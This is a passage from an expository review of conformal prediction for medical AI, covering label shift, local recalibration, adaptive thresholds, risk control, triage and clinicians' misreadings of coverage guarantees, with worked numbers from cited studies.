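In the earlier example of two hospitals, coverage fell from 90% to 80% because 40% of patients at the new hospital had the disease, compared with 10% at the old one. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) corrects for such a change by weighting calibration patients by diagnosis. The weight is the frequency of a patient's diagnosis at the new hospital divided by its frequency at the old one. Here it is 0.4/0.1 = 4 for patients with the disease and 0.6/0.9 = 2/3 for those without it.

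Among 1,000 calibration patients from the first hospital, the old threshold missed 40 with the disease and 60 without it. Their combined weight is 40 × 4 + 60 × ⅔ = 200 out of 1,000, which correctly predicts the 20% miss rate at the second hospital. Raising the threshold until the missed patients' weight falls to about 100 restores 90% coverage. The exact threshold differs slightly between candidate diagnoses because the calculation also includes the candidate's weight.

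This method requires each disease to produce the same findings at both hospitals. Podkopaev and Ramdas consider this reasonable in medicine because diseases cause symptoms, for instance when a model trained in ordinary times is used during a pandemic. The method needs only one weight per disease, which is generally easier to estimate than a ratio that depends on hundreds of features.

A hospital that doesn't know its disease frequencies can estimate them from the model's output. Suppose the model flags embolism in 80% of patients who have it and 10% of those who don't. If it flags 24% of patients at the new hospital, the frequency π must satisfy 0.8π + 0.1(1 − π) = 0.24, so π is 20%. But if a new scanner causes more false alarms, this calculation will overestimate the frequency. Podkopaev and Ramdas prove only that coverage with estimated frequencies approaches the target as the samples used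 for the estimate grow. In their tests on simulated data and wine ratings, ordinary prediction sets fell short of the target coverage, and weighting corrected most or all of the shortfall. Setting a separate threshold for each diagnosis also maintains coverage when disease frequencies change, and it doesn't require estimating them.

Weighting by diagnosis and weighting by findings generally rest on incompatible assumptions. If embolism becomes four times as common but produces the same findings as before, a patient with given findings is now more likely to have one. Weighting by findings assumes that the probability of embolism given those findings has not changed. The developer therefore has to know which kind of change has occurred, and may not be able to tell from patient records without diagnoses. Podkopaev and Ramdas call it "hopeless" to reason about uncertainty in a new population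 without any information about the type of change.

### Four procedures that all fell short

Yasar, Yagin and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification*, compared several conformal procedures on pancreatic cancer. Their model uses gene activity to sort tumours into two subtypes, classical and basal-like, which tend to respond differently to chemotherapy. They trained and calibrated it on one collection of 140 tumours and tested it on another of 150, with a target coverage of 95%.

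| Procedure | Coverage | Tumours without a single answer |
|---|---|---|
| Separate threshold for each subtype | 84.7% | 0.7% |
| The same, with weighted calibration tumours | 84.7% | 0.7% |
| CV+, which uses each calibration tumour with a model fitted without it | 78.0% | 4.7% |
| Conformal risk control, here equivalent to the standard recipe | 85.3% | 0.0% |

Yasar and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the difference between the collections. The calibration set was also too small to give each subtype its own threshold with a 95% guarantee. It had 21 tumours, nine of one subtype and 12 of the other. For a 95% target, the standard method uses the 10th smallest of the nine scores and the 13th smallest of the 12. Neither exists, so the method would have listed both subtypes for every tumour. Yasar and colleagues instead used the plain 95th percentile of each subtype's scores, so these thresholds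 had no 95% guarantee even for tumours from the original collection.

The fourth procedure did not have this flaw. It used the largest of the 21 scores as its threshold, and a single calibration of this kind has about a 4% chance (0.853²¹) of giving true coverage of 85.3% or less. Its shortfall is therefore more likely due to a difference between the collections.

Weighting made no difference at this target, probably because gene activity differed little between the two collections. On the genes that define the subtypes, a model trained to tell the collections apart did little better than chance. The link between gene activity and recorded subtype may have differed more, and weighting by findings cannot correct for that. Yasar and colleagues assigned each tumour's subtype by comparing its gene activity with the rest of its own collection, so the same tumour could have received a different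 label in the other collection. A second, established classifier agreed with only 70.7% of the labels in the test collection.

### Recalibrating on local patients

Yasar and colleagues then recalibrated on 37 labelled tumours from the test collection, without retraining the model, and repeated this with 20 random divisions of the data. The results are for separate thresholds.

| Target | Average coverage | Tumours without a single answer |
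|---|---|---|
| 95% | 98.4% | 61% |
| 90% | 97.3% | 50% |
| 80% | 89.3% | 7% |

Coverage exceeded every target, but at the 95% level the pathologist still had to assess most of the tumours. Recalibration adjusts the threshold to the model's local performance but does not improve that performance.

Local recalibration requires no assumption about how the hospitals differ. *Calibration of MRI-based reference intervals to new samples* points out that only the calibration patients and the new patient must be exchangeable, so the model's training data can come from anywhere. The hospital does not need to know what caused the change, as long as its patients do not change again.

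Recalibration worked well in *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs*. The researchers recalibrated on 1,000 images from an outside collection and tested on another 1,000. Coverage was 94.6%, 90.2% and 80.4% against targets of 95%, 90% and 80%. The 0.4-point shortfall is well within chance variation. At the 95% level, 6.4% of the outside images were assigned more than one possible cell type, compared with none in the original data. As in the recalibration test by Mehrtens and colleagues, though, the calibration and test images may have come from some of the same patients.

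Some hospitals will not need a correction. Papangelou and colleagues calibrated a classifier of lymphoma subtypes on one collection of samples and applied it unchanged to 789 samples from another. Coverage was 96.6% against a target of 95%, even though a statistical test detected a difference between the collections. The classifier gave two or three possible subtypes for about 38% of the samples. One successful transfer does not prove that the classifier can generalise to data with different distributions, although Papangelou and colleagues say they proved this. Both collections came from the same kind of preserved biopsy and the same gene-measuring chip, which may have kept the difference small.

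The main drawback of recalibrating at each hospital is the labour. If each of 500 hospitals needs 200 patients with confirmed diagnoses, the total is 100,000, and each hospital has to start again when it replaces a scanner or the developer updates the model. For a rare disease, a small hospital may take years to collect enough cases, and its patient population may change in that time. Regulators may also restrict who can change the threshold.

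### Adjusting the threshold as diagnoses arrive

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proposed adaptive conformal inference, the method that Lee tried on supply-chain records. The tool begins with a tolerated miss rate α₁, usually equal to the target α. Once the diagnosis of patient *t* is known, it computes

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ),

where errₜ is 1 if the prediction set missed the diagnosis and 0 if it did not, and γ is a small step size. The next patient's threshold uses αₜ₊₁ in place of α. With a 90% target and γ = 0.005, the value in their experiments, a miss lowers the tolerated rate by 0.45 percentage points and makes later sets longer. A success raises it by 0.05 points. Nine successes cancel one miss, so the rate settles only when the tool misses about one patient in ten.

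The guarantee requires no assumption about how patients change. If αₜ falls below 0, the tool lists every diagnosis and cannot miss, so αₜ rises again. If αₜ exceeds 1, the tool lists nothing and has to miss, so αₜ falls. It therefore always stays between −γ and 1 + γ, which limits how far misses and successes can get out of balance. After *T* patients,

|share of misses − α| ≤ (max{α₁, 1 − α₁} + γ) / (*T*γ).

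With the values above, the right-hand side is 181/*T*. After 1,000 patients, the theorem guarantees only that the tool has missed the diagnosis in at most 28% of them. Guaranteeing a miss rate within one percentage point of the target requires 18,100 patients. A step of 0.05 would reduce that number to 1,900, but three misses in a row could then push the tolerated rate from 10% to below zero, and the next patient would get a list of every diagnosis.

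These are worst cases, and the method can do much better. Gibbs and Candès used it to predict the daily volatility of 12 stocks. They show results for four, which they chose because a fixed method clearly failed on them. For these four, average coverage over two-year periods stayed about as close to 90% as could be expected given random variation, even for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. But each day's outcome in a market is known promptly, which is often not possible in a hospital.

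Good long-run coverage does not guarantee good coverage for the next patient. A tool that lists every possible diagnosis for nine out of every ten patients and none for the tenth has 90% coverage. More realistically, coverage might be 95% for nine months of the year and 75% during a three-month winter epidemic. If the hospital sees the same number of patients each month, annual coverage is 90%, but the tool is five times as likely to miss the correct diagnosis during the epidemic as in the rest of the year.

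Late diagnoses slow the method down. El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, show that with a delay of five steps, each patient's setting depends on the diagnosis of the patient five places earlier. The rule therefore splits into five separate sequences, each updated from only a fifth of the patients. The worst-case limit is then about five times as large, and a guarantee within one percentage point requires about 90,500 patients. *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026) describes a rule that updates one common setting whenever a diagnosis arrives. Some terms in its guarantee grow in proportion to the longest delay allowed, and the rule discards diagnoses that arrive later than that.

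How much a delay matters depends on how quickly the patient mix changes. In simulations, El Halabi and Brandt examined the ratio between the delay and the time over which past errors remain informative. This ratio explained performance well for the simplest kind of data and less consistently for others. By the same logic, a two-week wait for biopsy results should do little harm if the patient mix changes over years, but a lot if an epidemic passes within a month.

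Missing diagnoses are a more serious problem. Doctors do not order a scan or biopsy for everyone, so the method learns mainly from patients who seemed to need one, and its guarantee covers only patients whose outcomes it receives. Wrong diagnoses can make it adjust in the wrong direction. Suppose the tool leaves embolism off the list, the doctor treats the patient for pneumonia, and nobody orders the scan that would have found the clot. The record shows pneumonia, so the method counts the prediction as a success. It raises the tolerated miss rate by 0.05 percentage points when it should have lowered it by 0.45, and the tool becomes slightly more likely to miss the next embolism.

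## Why a set that contains the right diagnosis may not make a decision safe

Suppose a hospital avoids all these failures, and its prediction sets contain the true diagnosis for exactly 90% of patients. Some patients could still be seriously harmed, because coverage gives every missed diagnosis the same weight. Missing a pulmonary embolism lowers coverage as much as missing a cold.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 50 have an embolism. Two tools each miss 100 diagnoses, so both have 90% coverage. The first misses 100 colds, while the second misses 50 colds and all 50 embolisms. If a missed cold does one unit of harm and a missed embolism does 100, the total harm is 100 units with the first tool and 5,050 with the second.

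A set that contains the right diagnosis may still not help. Mehrtens and colleagues show this with a test that has only two possible answers, such as tumour or no tumour.

| Share of patients who get | Useful tool | Useless tool |
|---|---|---|
| One answer, and it is right | 80% | 0% |
| Both answers | 10% | 90% |
| One answer, and it is wrong | 10% | 10% |
| Coverage | 90% | 90% |

The first tool settles most cases, while the second gives the doctor no useful information about nine patients in ten and is wrong about the tenth. Having more diagnoses to choose from does not always help. When Mehrtens and colleagues grouped their seven kinds of skin lesion into benign and malignant, the distinction that matters most for treatment, most of the prediction sets were uninformative.

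A recent tool for predicting preterm birth was close to useless despite nearly meeting its coverage target. *A Leakage-Proof Benchmark and Conformal Selective Triage for Electrohysterogram-Based Preterm Birth Prediction* (Adetunji, 2026) used 300 recordings of the womb's electrical activity, 38 of them from pregnancies that ended early. Given one preterm and one term pregnancy, the model had a 49% chance of assigning the higher risk to the preterm one, which is no better than guessing. Its coverage was still 89.7%, against a target of 90%, because it listed both outcomes in 72.7% of its predictions.

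In the other 27.3% it gave a single answer, which was right 62.4% of the time. Predicting a term birth for every woman in the study would have been right 87.3% of the time. Adetunji instead describes the 62.4% accuracy as 4.9 times the share of preterm births, which is the wrong comparison.

### How far to trust a single answer

A natural way to use conformal prediction is to accept prediction sets with exactly one answer, called singletons, and send all other cases to a doctor. Olsson and colleagues did this in their prostate study, with a 99.9% coverage target. Besides ordinary biopsies, they tested 179 with unusual tissue, such as rare cancers and benign growths that resemble cancer.

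| | Ordinary biopsies | Unusual tissue |
|---|---|---|
| Biopsies | 794 | 179 |
| Errors by the AI alone | 14 | 44 |
| Errors with conformal prediction | 1 | 3 |
| Biopsies flagged for a pathologist | 175 (22%) | 143 (80%) |
| Wrong singletons | 1 of 619 (0.2%) | 3 of 36 (8.3%) |

Mehrtens and colleagues call this an incorrect use of conformal prediction. They argue that the method neither guarantees nor controls accuracy among singletons. Singletons tend to be more accurate than other predictions, but the researchers attribute this to the network's confidence scores and say a hospital could just as well accept the most confident answers directly.

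Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, settle much of this dispute for tests with two possible answers. A set with both answers cannot miss, and an empty set always misses. All remaining misses must therefore be wrong singletons, so

P(wrong | singleton) = (α − P(empty set)) / P(singleton),

where α is the tool's actual miss rate. For the useful tool above, this is 0.1/0.9, or 11%. For the useless one it is 0.1/0.1, or 100%. The preterm birth tool had a miss rate of 10.3% and no empty sets, so the formula gives 0.103/0.273, or 38% wrong, which agrees with Adetunji's result.

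Coverage therefore limits the errors among singletons, contrary to what Mehrtens and colleagues say. But they are right that the developer cannot choose the limit in advance, because it depends on how many singletons the tool produces. With three or more possible diagnoses, some misses occur in longer lists, so the formula gives only an upper limit.

A hospital can estimate this error rate without knowing any diagnoses. If a tool with a 90% target produces 400 singletons and 20 empty sets for 1,000 patients, about 100 sets should miss the right diagnosis. Twenty of those are the empty sets, so about 80 of the 400 singletons, or 20%, should be wrong. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues add that a tool calibrated only once needs an extra allowance for an unlucky calibration set, which earlier papers had left out. The estimate also fails when new patients differ from the calibration patients.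 In the Boston kidney-disease test, logistic regression gave every patient a single answer, so the formula would have predicted a 10% error rate, but the actual rate was 76%.

*Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (2025) proposes a nonconformity score designed to produce more singletons, or sets with only one diagnosis, at the same coverage. With two possible diagnoses, no empty sets and 90% coverage, raising the share of singletons from 40% to 80% would reduce the error rate among singletons from 25% to 12.5%. With more than two diagnoses, that error rate may not fall, because misses can move from larger sets into singletons.

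For the prostate biopsies, a true miss rate of 0.1% would mean that at most 0.13% of singletons were wrong. However, the theorem does not support a 99.9% target here, because Olsson and colleagues used a separate threshold for each diagnosis. That target requires at least 999 calibration biopsies of each kind, and they had 366 with cancer and 471 without. Under the standard rule, every biopsy would have received both answers. They could report singletons only because their calculation, as they describe it, does not count the new biopsy along with the calibration ones. With their calibration data, the theorem supports coverage of about 99.7% for cancers and 99.8% for benign biopsies. One error in 794 would be compatible with a true error rate of up to 0.7% even if the biopsies were independent, but they came from only 123 men.

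The tool flagged 80% of the biopsies of unusual tissue. This was sensible, because the AI had rarely or never seen such tissue, and it prevented most of the 44 errors. But one in 12 of the remaining answers was wrong, despite the 99.9% target. The tool didn't give a correct single diagnosis for any of the 108 benign growths, flagging 106 and calling the other two cancer.

Olsson and colleagues compared their method with an AI that had to answer every case. A fairer test would have let the AI skip the 22% of cases it was least confident about. With two possible diagnoses and a score based on the model's probability, a set contains a single diagnosis when the probability of cancer is above one cut-off or below another. Conformal prediction provided a principled way to set those cut-offs, but most of the benefit came from the network's ranking of the cases and from the pathologists who read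 the flagged ones.

Mehrtens and colleagues prefer selective classification, which guarantees the accuracy of accepted answers directly:

P(top answer is right | its score is at least λ) ≥ 1 − α.

Of the patients whose top answer the tool accepts, at least 90% (say) will have that diagnosis. The developer uses labelled patients to choose the cut-off, λ, so that this holds with confidence 1 − δ. New patients must still resemble the labelled ones, and enough of them must pass the cut-off. In Mehrtens and colleagues' experiments on tissue slides, the accuracy they could guarantee hardly rose once the tool rejected more than 40% of images, unless they used far more than 1,000 calibration images.

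Zwart suggests a simpler check for tools with two possible answers. After fixing the thresholds, the developer runs the tool on a second group of labelled patients and counts how often each kind of set occurs with each true diagnosis. If six of 300 patients receive a set containing only the wrong diagnosis, the true rate is between 0.7% and 4.3% with 95% confidence. The same counts show how often the tool gives both answers, so they would distinguish the useful tool from the useless one.

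### Limiting a chosen kind of harm

Conformal risk control replaces the count of misses with a loss, which is a number for how bad each error is. The loss might be 100 for a missed embolism and 1 for a missed cold, or it might be the share of a tumour that an outline leaves out. It must have a maximum, *B*, and must never increase when the prediction set grows. The developer uses the strictest threshold λ for which

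[*L*₁(λ) + … + *L*ₙ(λ) + *B*] / (*n* + 1) ≤ α,

where *L*ᵢ(λ) is the loss for calibration patient *i*. The extra *B* stands for the new patient, whose loss is unknown and might be the maximum. The guarantee is then

E[loss for a new patient] ≤ α.

The average loss will not exceed the chosen limit as long as new patients are exchangeable with the calibration patients. If the loss is 1 for any miss and 0 otherwise, this is the guarantee of ordinary conformal prediction.

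Heavier penalties require more data. According to *Anatomically-aware conformal prediction for medical image segmentation with random walks* (2026), the method needs at least *B*/α − 1 calibration cases to do better than its most cautious setting, where *B* is the largest possible loss and α is the limit on average loss. Ordinary 90% coverage needs nine cases. With a loss of 100 for a missed embolism and a limit of 0.5 per patient, the minimum is 199.

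That limit would allow one missed embolism for every 200 patients. The tool could then miss a tenth of embolisms if 5% of patients have one, and all of them if only 0.5% do. Weighting by harm makes dangerous misses count for more, but it still controls only an average, so the developer has to consider how common the disease is when setting the limit.

The guarantee holds up well in tests on data from a single source. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) applied it to tumour outlines, with a 10% limit on the average share of tumour pixels missed. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, each with 1,000 calibration images, the average was 9.87%. Missing less tumour means marking more healthy tissue as tumour. *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) fine-tuned an already trained model for the controlled loss, which lowered the false positive rate by 23% to 42% on average without exceeding the limit on missed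 tumour.

*Conformal Risk Control for Pulmonary Nodule Detection* (Hulsman, Comte and colleagues, 2024) uses the method to find nodules, small growths that can be an early sign of lung cancer, on chest scans. The loss is the share of a patient's nodules that the tool misses. The researchers chose this over the usual count of nodules across all scans, which can hide failures. If one patient has nine nodules and another has one, a tool that finds only the first patient's nodules has found 90% of the total but missed the second patient's only nodule.

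Four radiologists had marked the scans, and they often disagreed. Of 2,669 spots that at least one of them called a nodule of 3 mm or more, all four had marked only 928. Hulsman and colleagues therefore repeated the test with different definitions of a true nodule. The target was to find 90% of each patient's nodules on average.

| Radiologists who had to agree | Found with a fixed cut-off of 0.5 | False alarms per scan | Found with risk control | False alarms per scan |
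|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 71.3% | 1.7 | 90.7% | 118.4 |
| At least 2 | 83.4% | 2.1 | 90.7% | 14.2 |
| At least 3 | 90.3% | 1.7 | 91.4% | 2.3 |
| All 4 | 90.6% | 2.0 | 91.4% | 2.8 |

When at least three radiologists had to agree on a nodule for it to count, risk control found slightly more nodules than the fixed cut-off but raised about one extra false alarm for every two scans. When one radiologist's mark was enough, the method still met its target and the guarantee was just as valid, but it raised 118 false alarms per scan, which no radiologist could work with.

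All the scans in the study contained at least one nodule, so the false alarm rate among people without nodules, who also attend screening, is unknown. The loss also treats malignant and benign nodules alike. Hulsman and colleagues acknowledge that patients might want a guarantee for malignant nodules in particular, and note that extensions of the method can provide one.

### Guarantees for the patients on whom doctors act

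Before acting on a result, a doctor wants to know how often results of that kind are right. Conformal triage addresses this question without constructing any prediction sets. It sorts patients into a high-risk, a low-risk and an uncertain group, and guarantees that

P(disease | high-risk group) ≥ 1 − α₁ and P(no disease | low-risk group) ≥ 1 − α₂.

These two probabilities are the positive and negative predictive values. At least a chosen share of the patients called high-risk have the disease, and at least a chosen share of those called low-risk do not. Both statements hold with a chosen level of confidence over the random draw of calibration patients, assuming that those patients represent later ones and have accurate diagnoses.

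Researchers tested the method on head CT scans from Massachusetts General Hospital, using a model that looks for bleeding, tumours and other major abnormalities. They calibrated the method on 3,000 scans, targeting a positive predictive value of 90% and a negative predictive value of 95%. A single cut-off with the same negative predictive value produced 233 false positives (45% of the scans it called positive), while the method produced 8 (5%) and abstained on 14% of scans.

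Those percentages imply that the number of scans called positive fell from about 520 to about 160, and that the number of real abnormalities among them fell from about 285 to about 150. The other abnormalities moved to the uncertain group or, within the permitted error, to the low-risk group. Fewer false alarms may well be worth this, but the result shows that a tool can meet its target predictive values while placing fewer sick patients in the group that gets attention first.

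A target for the negative predictive value also means little when the disease is rare. If only 4% of scans are abnormal, a tool that calls every scan low-risk has a negative predictive value of 96%, which meets the 95% target.

The study also shows why local calibration is useful and why accurate labels matter. A rule that a neuroradiologist wrote to sort the scans had a positive predictive value of 92% on one collection but 70% on another. Conformal triage kept both positive and negative predictive values at their targets on further scans from the collection used for calibration. Its negative predictive value fell short on a smaller collection that a senior neuroradiologist had labelled with particular care. The researchers attribute this to the calibration labels, which came from routine reports that had missed some abnormalities.

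StratCP, from Zitnik Lab's *Act or Defer* (2026), combines selection with prediction sets. It first selects patients for whom a doctor could act on the model's answer, then gives each remaining patient a prediction set. It offers two guarantees:

E[wrong selections / all selections] ≤ α, and P(the set contains the true diagnosis | the patient was deferred) ≥ 1 − α.

The first quantity is the false discovery rate, which counts as zero when the tool selects nobody. For example, at most 5% of the selected answers are wrong on average, and at least 95% of the deferred patients have their true diagnosis in the set.

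To select patients with a particular tumour mutation, for example, the method compares each new patient's score with those of calibration patients. Suppose that, among 999 calibration patients, four who lack the mutation have scores at least as high as the new patient's. The new patient's *p*-value is then (4 + 1)/1,000 = 0.005. If ten of 100 new patients have *p*-values of 0.005 or less, the expected number of wrong selections at that cut-off is at most 100 × 0.005 = 0.5. That is 5% of ten, so the tool can select all ten under the usual rule for controlling false discoveries at 5%.

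The deferred patients are harder to diagnose than average, so a threshold calculated from all patients would be too strict for them. StratCP therefore calibrates their sets only on patients it would also have deferred.

In a brain tumour test with a limit of 5%, 4.6% of the IDH mutation findings selected by StratCP were wrong, compared with 9.6% of those selected by standard conformal prediction. In a task with 39 eye conditions, both methods stayed within the limit, but StratCP selected an average of 119 patients, compared with 98 for standard conformal prediction. A version for electronic health records, also called *Act or Defer*, controls false discoveries separately for each outcome, with the largest reported gains for rarer and more serious outcomes.

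StratCP comes closer than ordinary coverage to what a doctor needs, but it requires labelled patients from the hospital where it will be used, and its limit on the false discovery rate still holds only on average. If a tool selects nobody in half of its batches and gets 10% of its selections wrong in the rest, its false discovery rate is 5%. This rate also counts an unnecessary scan the same as an unnecessary operation. Patients benefit from the second guarantee only if doctors handle the deferred cases well.

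### Text that is correct but incomplete

When language models summarise records or extract findings from reports, they produce a collection of statements instead of choosing from a fixed list. A common safeguard scores each statement and removes those with low scores. This can limit the share of false statements among those that remain, but it does not control what the text leaves out, so even an empty summary would meet the limit.

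Shrestha and Kim (2026), in *Conformal Prediction for Risk-Controlled Medical Entity Extraction Across Clinical Domains*, had two 2025 models extract findings from 100 chest X-ray reports and compared the results with physicians' annotations. They used half of the extracted findings to choose a cut-off, aiming for

E[wrong findings accepted / all findings accepted] ≤ 0.1.

At least 90% of the accepted findings should be right on average, if the calibration findings are representative of later ones. The last row of the table is the product of the first two rows and is approximate.

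| | GPT-4.1 | Llama-4-Maverick |
|---|---|---|
| Annotated findings that the model extracted | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Correct extractions that passed the filter | 44.5% | 82.4% |
| Accepted findings that were right | 87.6% | 87.0% |
| Annotated findings left after filtering | 38% | 67% |

Neither model quite reached 90%. One likely reason is that the cut-off only had to meet the limit on the calibration half, with no margin for chance. Findings from the same report also tend to resemble each other, so the effective sample size was smaller than the number of findings.

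The false discovery rate also breaks the rule that a larger set must never have a larger loss, because accepting one more finding can raise or lower the share of accepted findings that are wrong. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the theory to such cases. Its test on polyp images needed only a negligible correction, so this problem may be small in practice.

The omissions are more serious. After filtering, GPT-4.1's output was missing more than 60% of the annotated findings. When Shrestha and Kim set a separate cut-off for each type of finding, the filter rejected every finding that the models had labelled as uncertain. These findings, which radiologists describe with phrases such as "cannot exclude", often call for another test, but a doctor who read only the filtered output would not learn of them.

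Averages can hide problems in text too. Shrestha and Kim had GPT-4.1 extract 110,664 facts from drug labels, and another language model judged 97.7% of them correct. A single cut-off with a 5% error limit accepted all of them, although only 74.3% of the facts about use in children were correct. With separate cut-offs for each type of fact, the filter rejected all the facts about children and 41.5% of those about contraindications, the conditions in which a patient should not take the drug. A doctor checking whether a drug is safe for a patient needs a complete list of contraindications.

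A developer could use conformal risk control to limit omissions instead, as in the nodule study, if someone had annotated everything the calibration texts should contain. But a filter can only remove findings, and GPT-4.1 missed 14.4% of the annotated findings before any filtering, so no cut-off could bring its omissions down to 10%.

A model can instead decline to answer. Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, in *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026), tested language models on multiple-choice medical questions and found that even highly accurate ones often failed to abstain when they were uncertain.

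### Which decisions prediction sets suit

The best way to express uncertainty depends on the decision maker's goal. Someone who wants the best average outcome should use calibrated probabilities and choose the action with the highest expected benefit. In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025) proved that prediction sets are the right tool for cautious decision makers, who want an outcome they can count on with high probability. These decision makers should find the worst result each action could have under any diagnosis in the set, then choose the action whose worst result is best.

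They tested the rule on chest X-rays with the following benefit scores, which they drew up with the help of AI.

| True condition | No action | Antibiotics | Quarantine | More tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Pneumonia | 0 | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| COVID-19 | 0 | 3 | 10 | 8 |
| Other lung opacity | 1 | 4 | 4 | 10 |

If the set is {normal, pneumonia}, the worst scores are 0 for no action, 2 for antibiotics, 2 for quarantine and 4 for more tests. The rule chooses more tests because its worst score is the highest of these. Suppose the calibrated probabilities are 60% for normal and 40% for pneumonia. No action then has an average score of 6.0, compared with 5.2 for either antibiotics or more tests, so someone who maximises the average would choose no action and send the patient home.

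The method of Kiyani and colleagues also uses these scores to decide which diagnoses go into each set. Its guarantee is

P(actual benefit ≥ promised benefit) ≥ 1 − α,

where the promised benefit is the worst score of the chosen action over the diagnoses in the set. In words, patients do at least as well as promised in at least 98% of cases, say. This again assumes exchangeability, and it also requires scores that reflect what the decision maker values.

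In the experiment, maximising the average led to no action for more than 60% of patients with COVID-19. With a 98% target, the cautious method reduced this to below 10%, while the average benefit fell by less than 5%. Part of this gain in safety may come from how the outcomes were scored. Leaving pneumonia untreated scored 0, only two points less than giving antibiotics to a healthy person. If it scored −10 instead, no action in the example above would average 2.0, and maximising the average would also lead to treatment or more tests. A hospital that can state how bad each error is may therefore not need prediction sets to make cautious decisions, as long as its probabilities are well calibrated.

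The guarantee also does not limit how bad the outcome is for the remaining 2% of patients. *Conformal Risk Training* presents a method that can control the average loss among the worst cases, but tests this on battery storage, not patients. Kiyani and colleagues leave guarantees for particular diagnoses and particular actions to future work.

The "worst case" in their rule is only the worst among the diagnoses in the set. For the breathless patient with the set {pneumonia, heart failure}, the rule would choose whatever works best if the patient has one of those two diseases. It would give no weight to the embolism, even though the model gave it a 15% probability.

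## How clinicians understand and act on uncertainty outputs

A doctor will probably combine a prediction set with everything else they know about the patient rather than apply a formal decision rule to it. If the set is {pneumonia, heart failure} but the doctor suspects an embolism, they can still order a scan. Whether they do may depend on what they think "90% coverage" means for this patient and on how the software presents it.

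### Reading an average as one patient's chance

The easiest mistake is to read 90% coverage as a 90% chance that a particular patient's prediction set contains the right diagnosis, and experts make it too. In 2023 Banerji and colleagues published a commentary in *Nature Medicine* that called for clinical AI to report its uncertainty for each patient. They rightly noted that developers usually aim for high accuracy across a population, which can hide poor performance for a particular person. They wanted tools to abstain and bring in a human expert when a prediction is too uncertain. For this they proposed conformal prediction, which they described as a tool "that can produce personalized measures of uncertainty".

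Hullman, who quotes this passage, accepts the aim but objects that no method can guarantee coverage for each individual without assumptions about the data. In a reply to a reader, Hullman suggested that the confusion arises because the tool builds each set from the patient's own data, so the set is individual, but the 90% is still an average over everyone. Hullman and colleagues later cited the commentary as an example of the misreading.

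*Toward uncertainty-aware clinical decision support for treatment response prediction in metastatic NSCLC*, a study of advanced lung cancer, argues that a clinical model must convey how much confidence its prediction deserves for the individual patient, and presents conformal prediction as the way to do this. MIT EECS's news article *Making AI models more trustworthy for high-stakes settings* describes sets that come with "a guarantee that the correct diagnosis is somewhere in the set". That sentence gives no coverage rate, so a doctor who read only that far would think the set always contains the correct diagnosis. By contrast, *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of screening for retinal disease, warns that coverage close to the target does not guarantee reliable predictions for individual patients. In that study, conformal prediction brought coverage close to its target even where the models'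 uncorrected sets had covered fewer than 40% of cases.

The misreading does more harm with some tools than with others. A doctor who assumed the breathless patient's set had a 90% chance of containing the right answer would be only slightly overconfident, if the model's probabilities are calibrated. With the preterm birth tool, a doctor who expected one in ten single answers to be wrong would have found nearly four in ten wrong. When that tool listed both outcomes, the set always contained the right one, so 90% was too low.

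One of Hullman's readers suggested a modest interpretation that holds up: if a tool with a 90% target cannot narrow a patient's set to one answer, it cannot classify that patient at that level of accuracy. Hullman accepted this, provided nobody takes it as the probability that the patient has the disease. The lung cancer study interprets its own ambiguous sets similarly. If a set contains both "will respond" and "will not respond", the measured biomarkers are not enough to predict the patient's response, so the patient needs closer monitoring or more tests, and the doctor should not change the treatment because of the ambiguous result.

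Hullman also found that some papers applying the method misdescribe the nonconformity score as a measure of how unusual a patient is compared with the training data, as if it could detect distribution shift. But a model can assign a high probability to a wrong diagnosis for an unfamiliar patient, and that diagnosis then gets a low score and enters the prediction set.

Dismissing the whole approach is the opposite error. Hullman describes sceptical papers that argue prediction sets are unreliable when populations change or for particular groups of patients, and that treat the simplest version of the method as the only one. Dismissing the method would have been a mistake in the intensive-care study by You and colleagues, where using a separate threshold for each outcome greatly raised the decision trees' coverage of deaths.

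### What confidence intervals suggest

How often doctors misread coverage is unknown. Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, say it is unclear whether the guarantee is open to the same misconceptions as confidence intervals. A 95% confidence interval is a range produced by a procedure that captures the true value 95% of the time over many repeated samples. As with coverage, the rate describes the procedure, not any one range.

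Misreading confidence intervals has been common even among scientists. In 2014 Hoekstra and colleagues asked 120 researchers and 442 students in psychology to judge six false statements about a confidence interval, including that the true mean had a 95% probability of lying in the particular interval shown. Both groups accepted more than three on average, so research experience evidently did little to prevent these errors.

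This is only indirect evidence about doctors, because the participants judged formal statements and had no patient to treat. A doctor's result on such a test may not predict whether they would use a prediction set sensibly or trust the tool too much. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* raises a related concern, which it did not test, that inexperienced clinicians will take the guarantee as a reason to calibrate on too few patients.

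### Prediction sets in experiments with lay people

Experiments on how people make decisions are more informative than questions about definitions. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) report the clearest result in favour of prediction sets in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*. They randomly assigned 450 paid volunteers to one of three tasks and one of three kinds of help: none, a fixed list of the model's three likeliest answers, or a conformal prediction set. They matched the coverage of the two kinds of list and told participants what it was. Any advantage of the sets therefore had to come from being shorter on average and varying in length with the model's uncertainty.

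The table gives the improvement in accuracy as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread among participants. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one.

| Task | Coverage of the sets | Average set size | Gain over no help | Gain over a list of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming an object in a photograph shown for 0.22 seconds | 94% | 1.7 of 20 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
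| Naming the emotion in an online comment | 92% | 2.5 of 10 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Classifying a name in a sentence | 98% | 1.8 of 10 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

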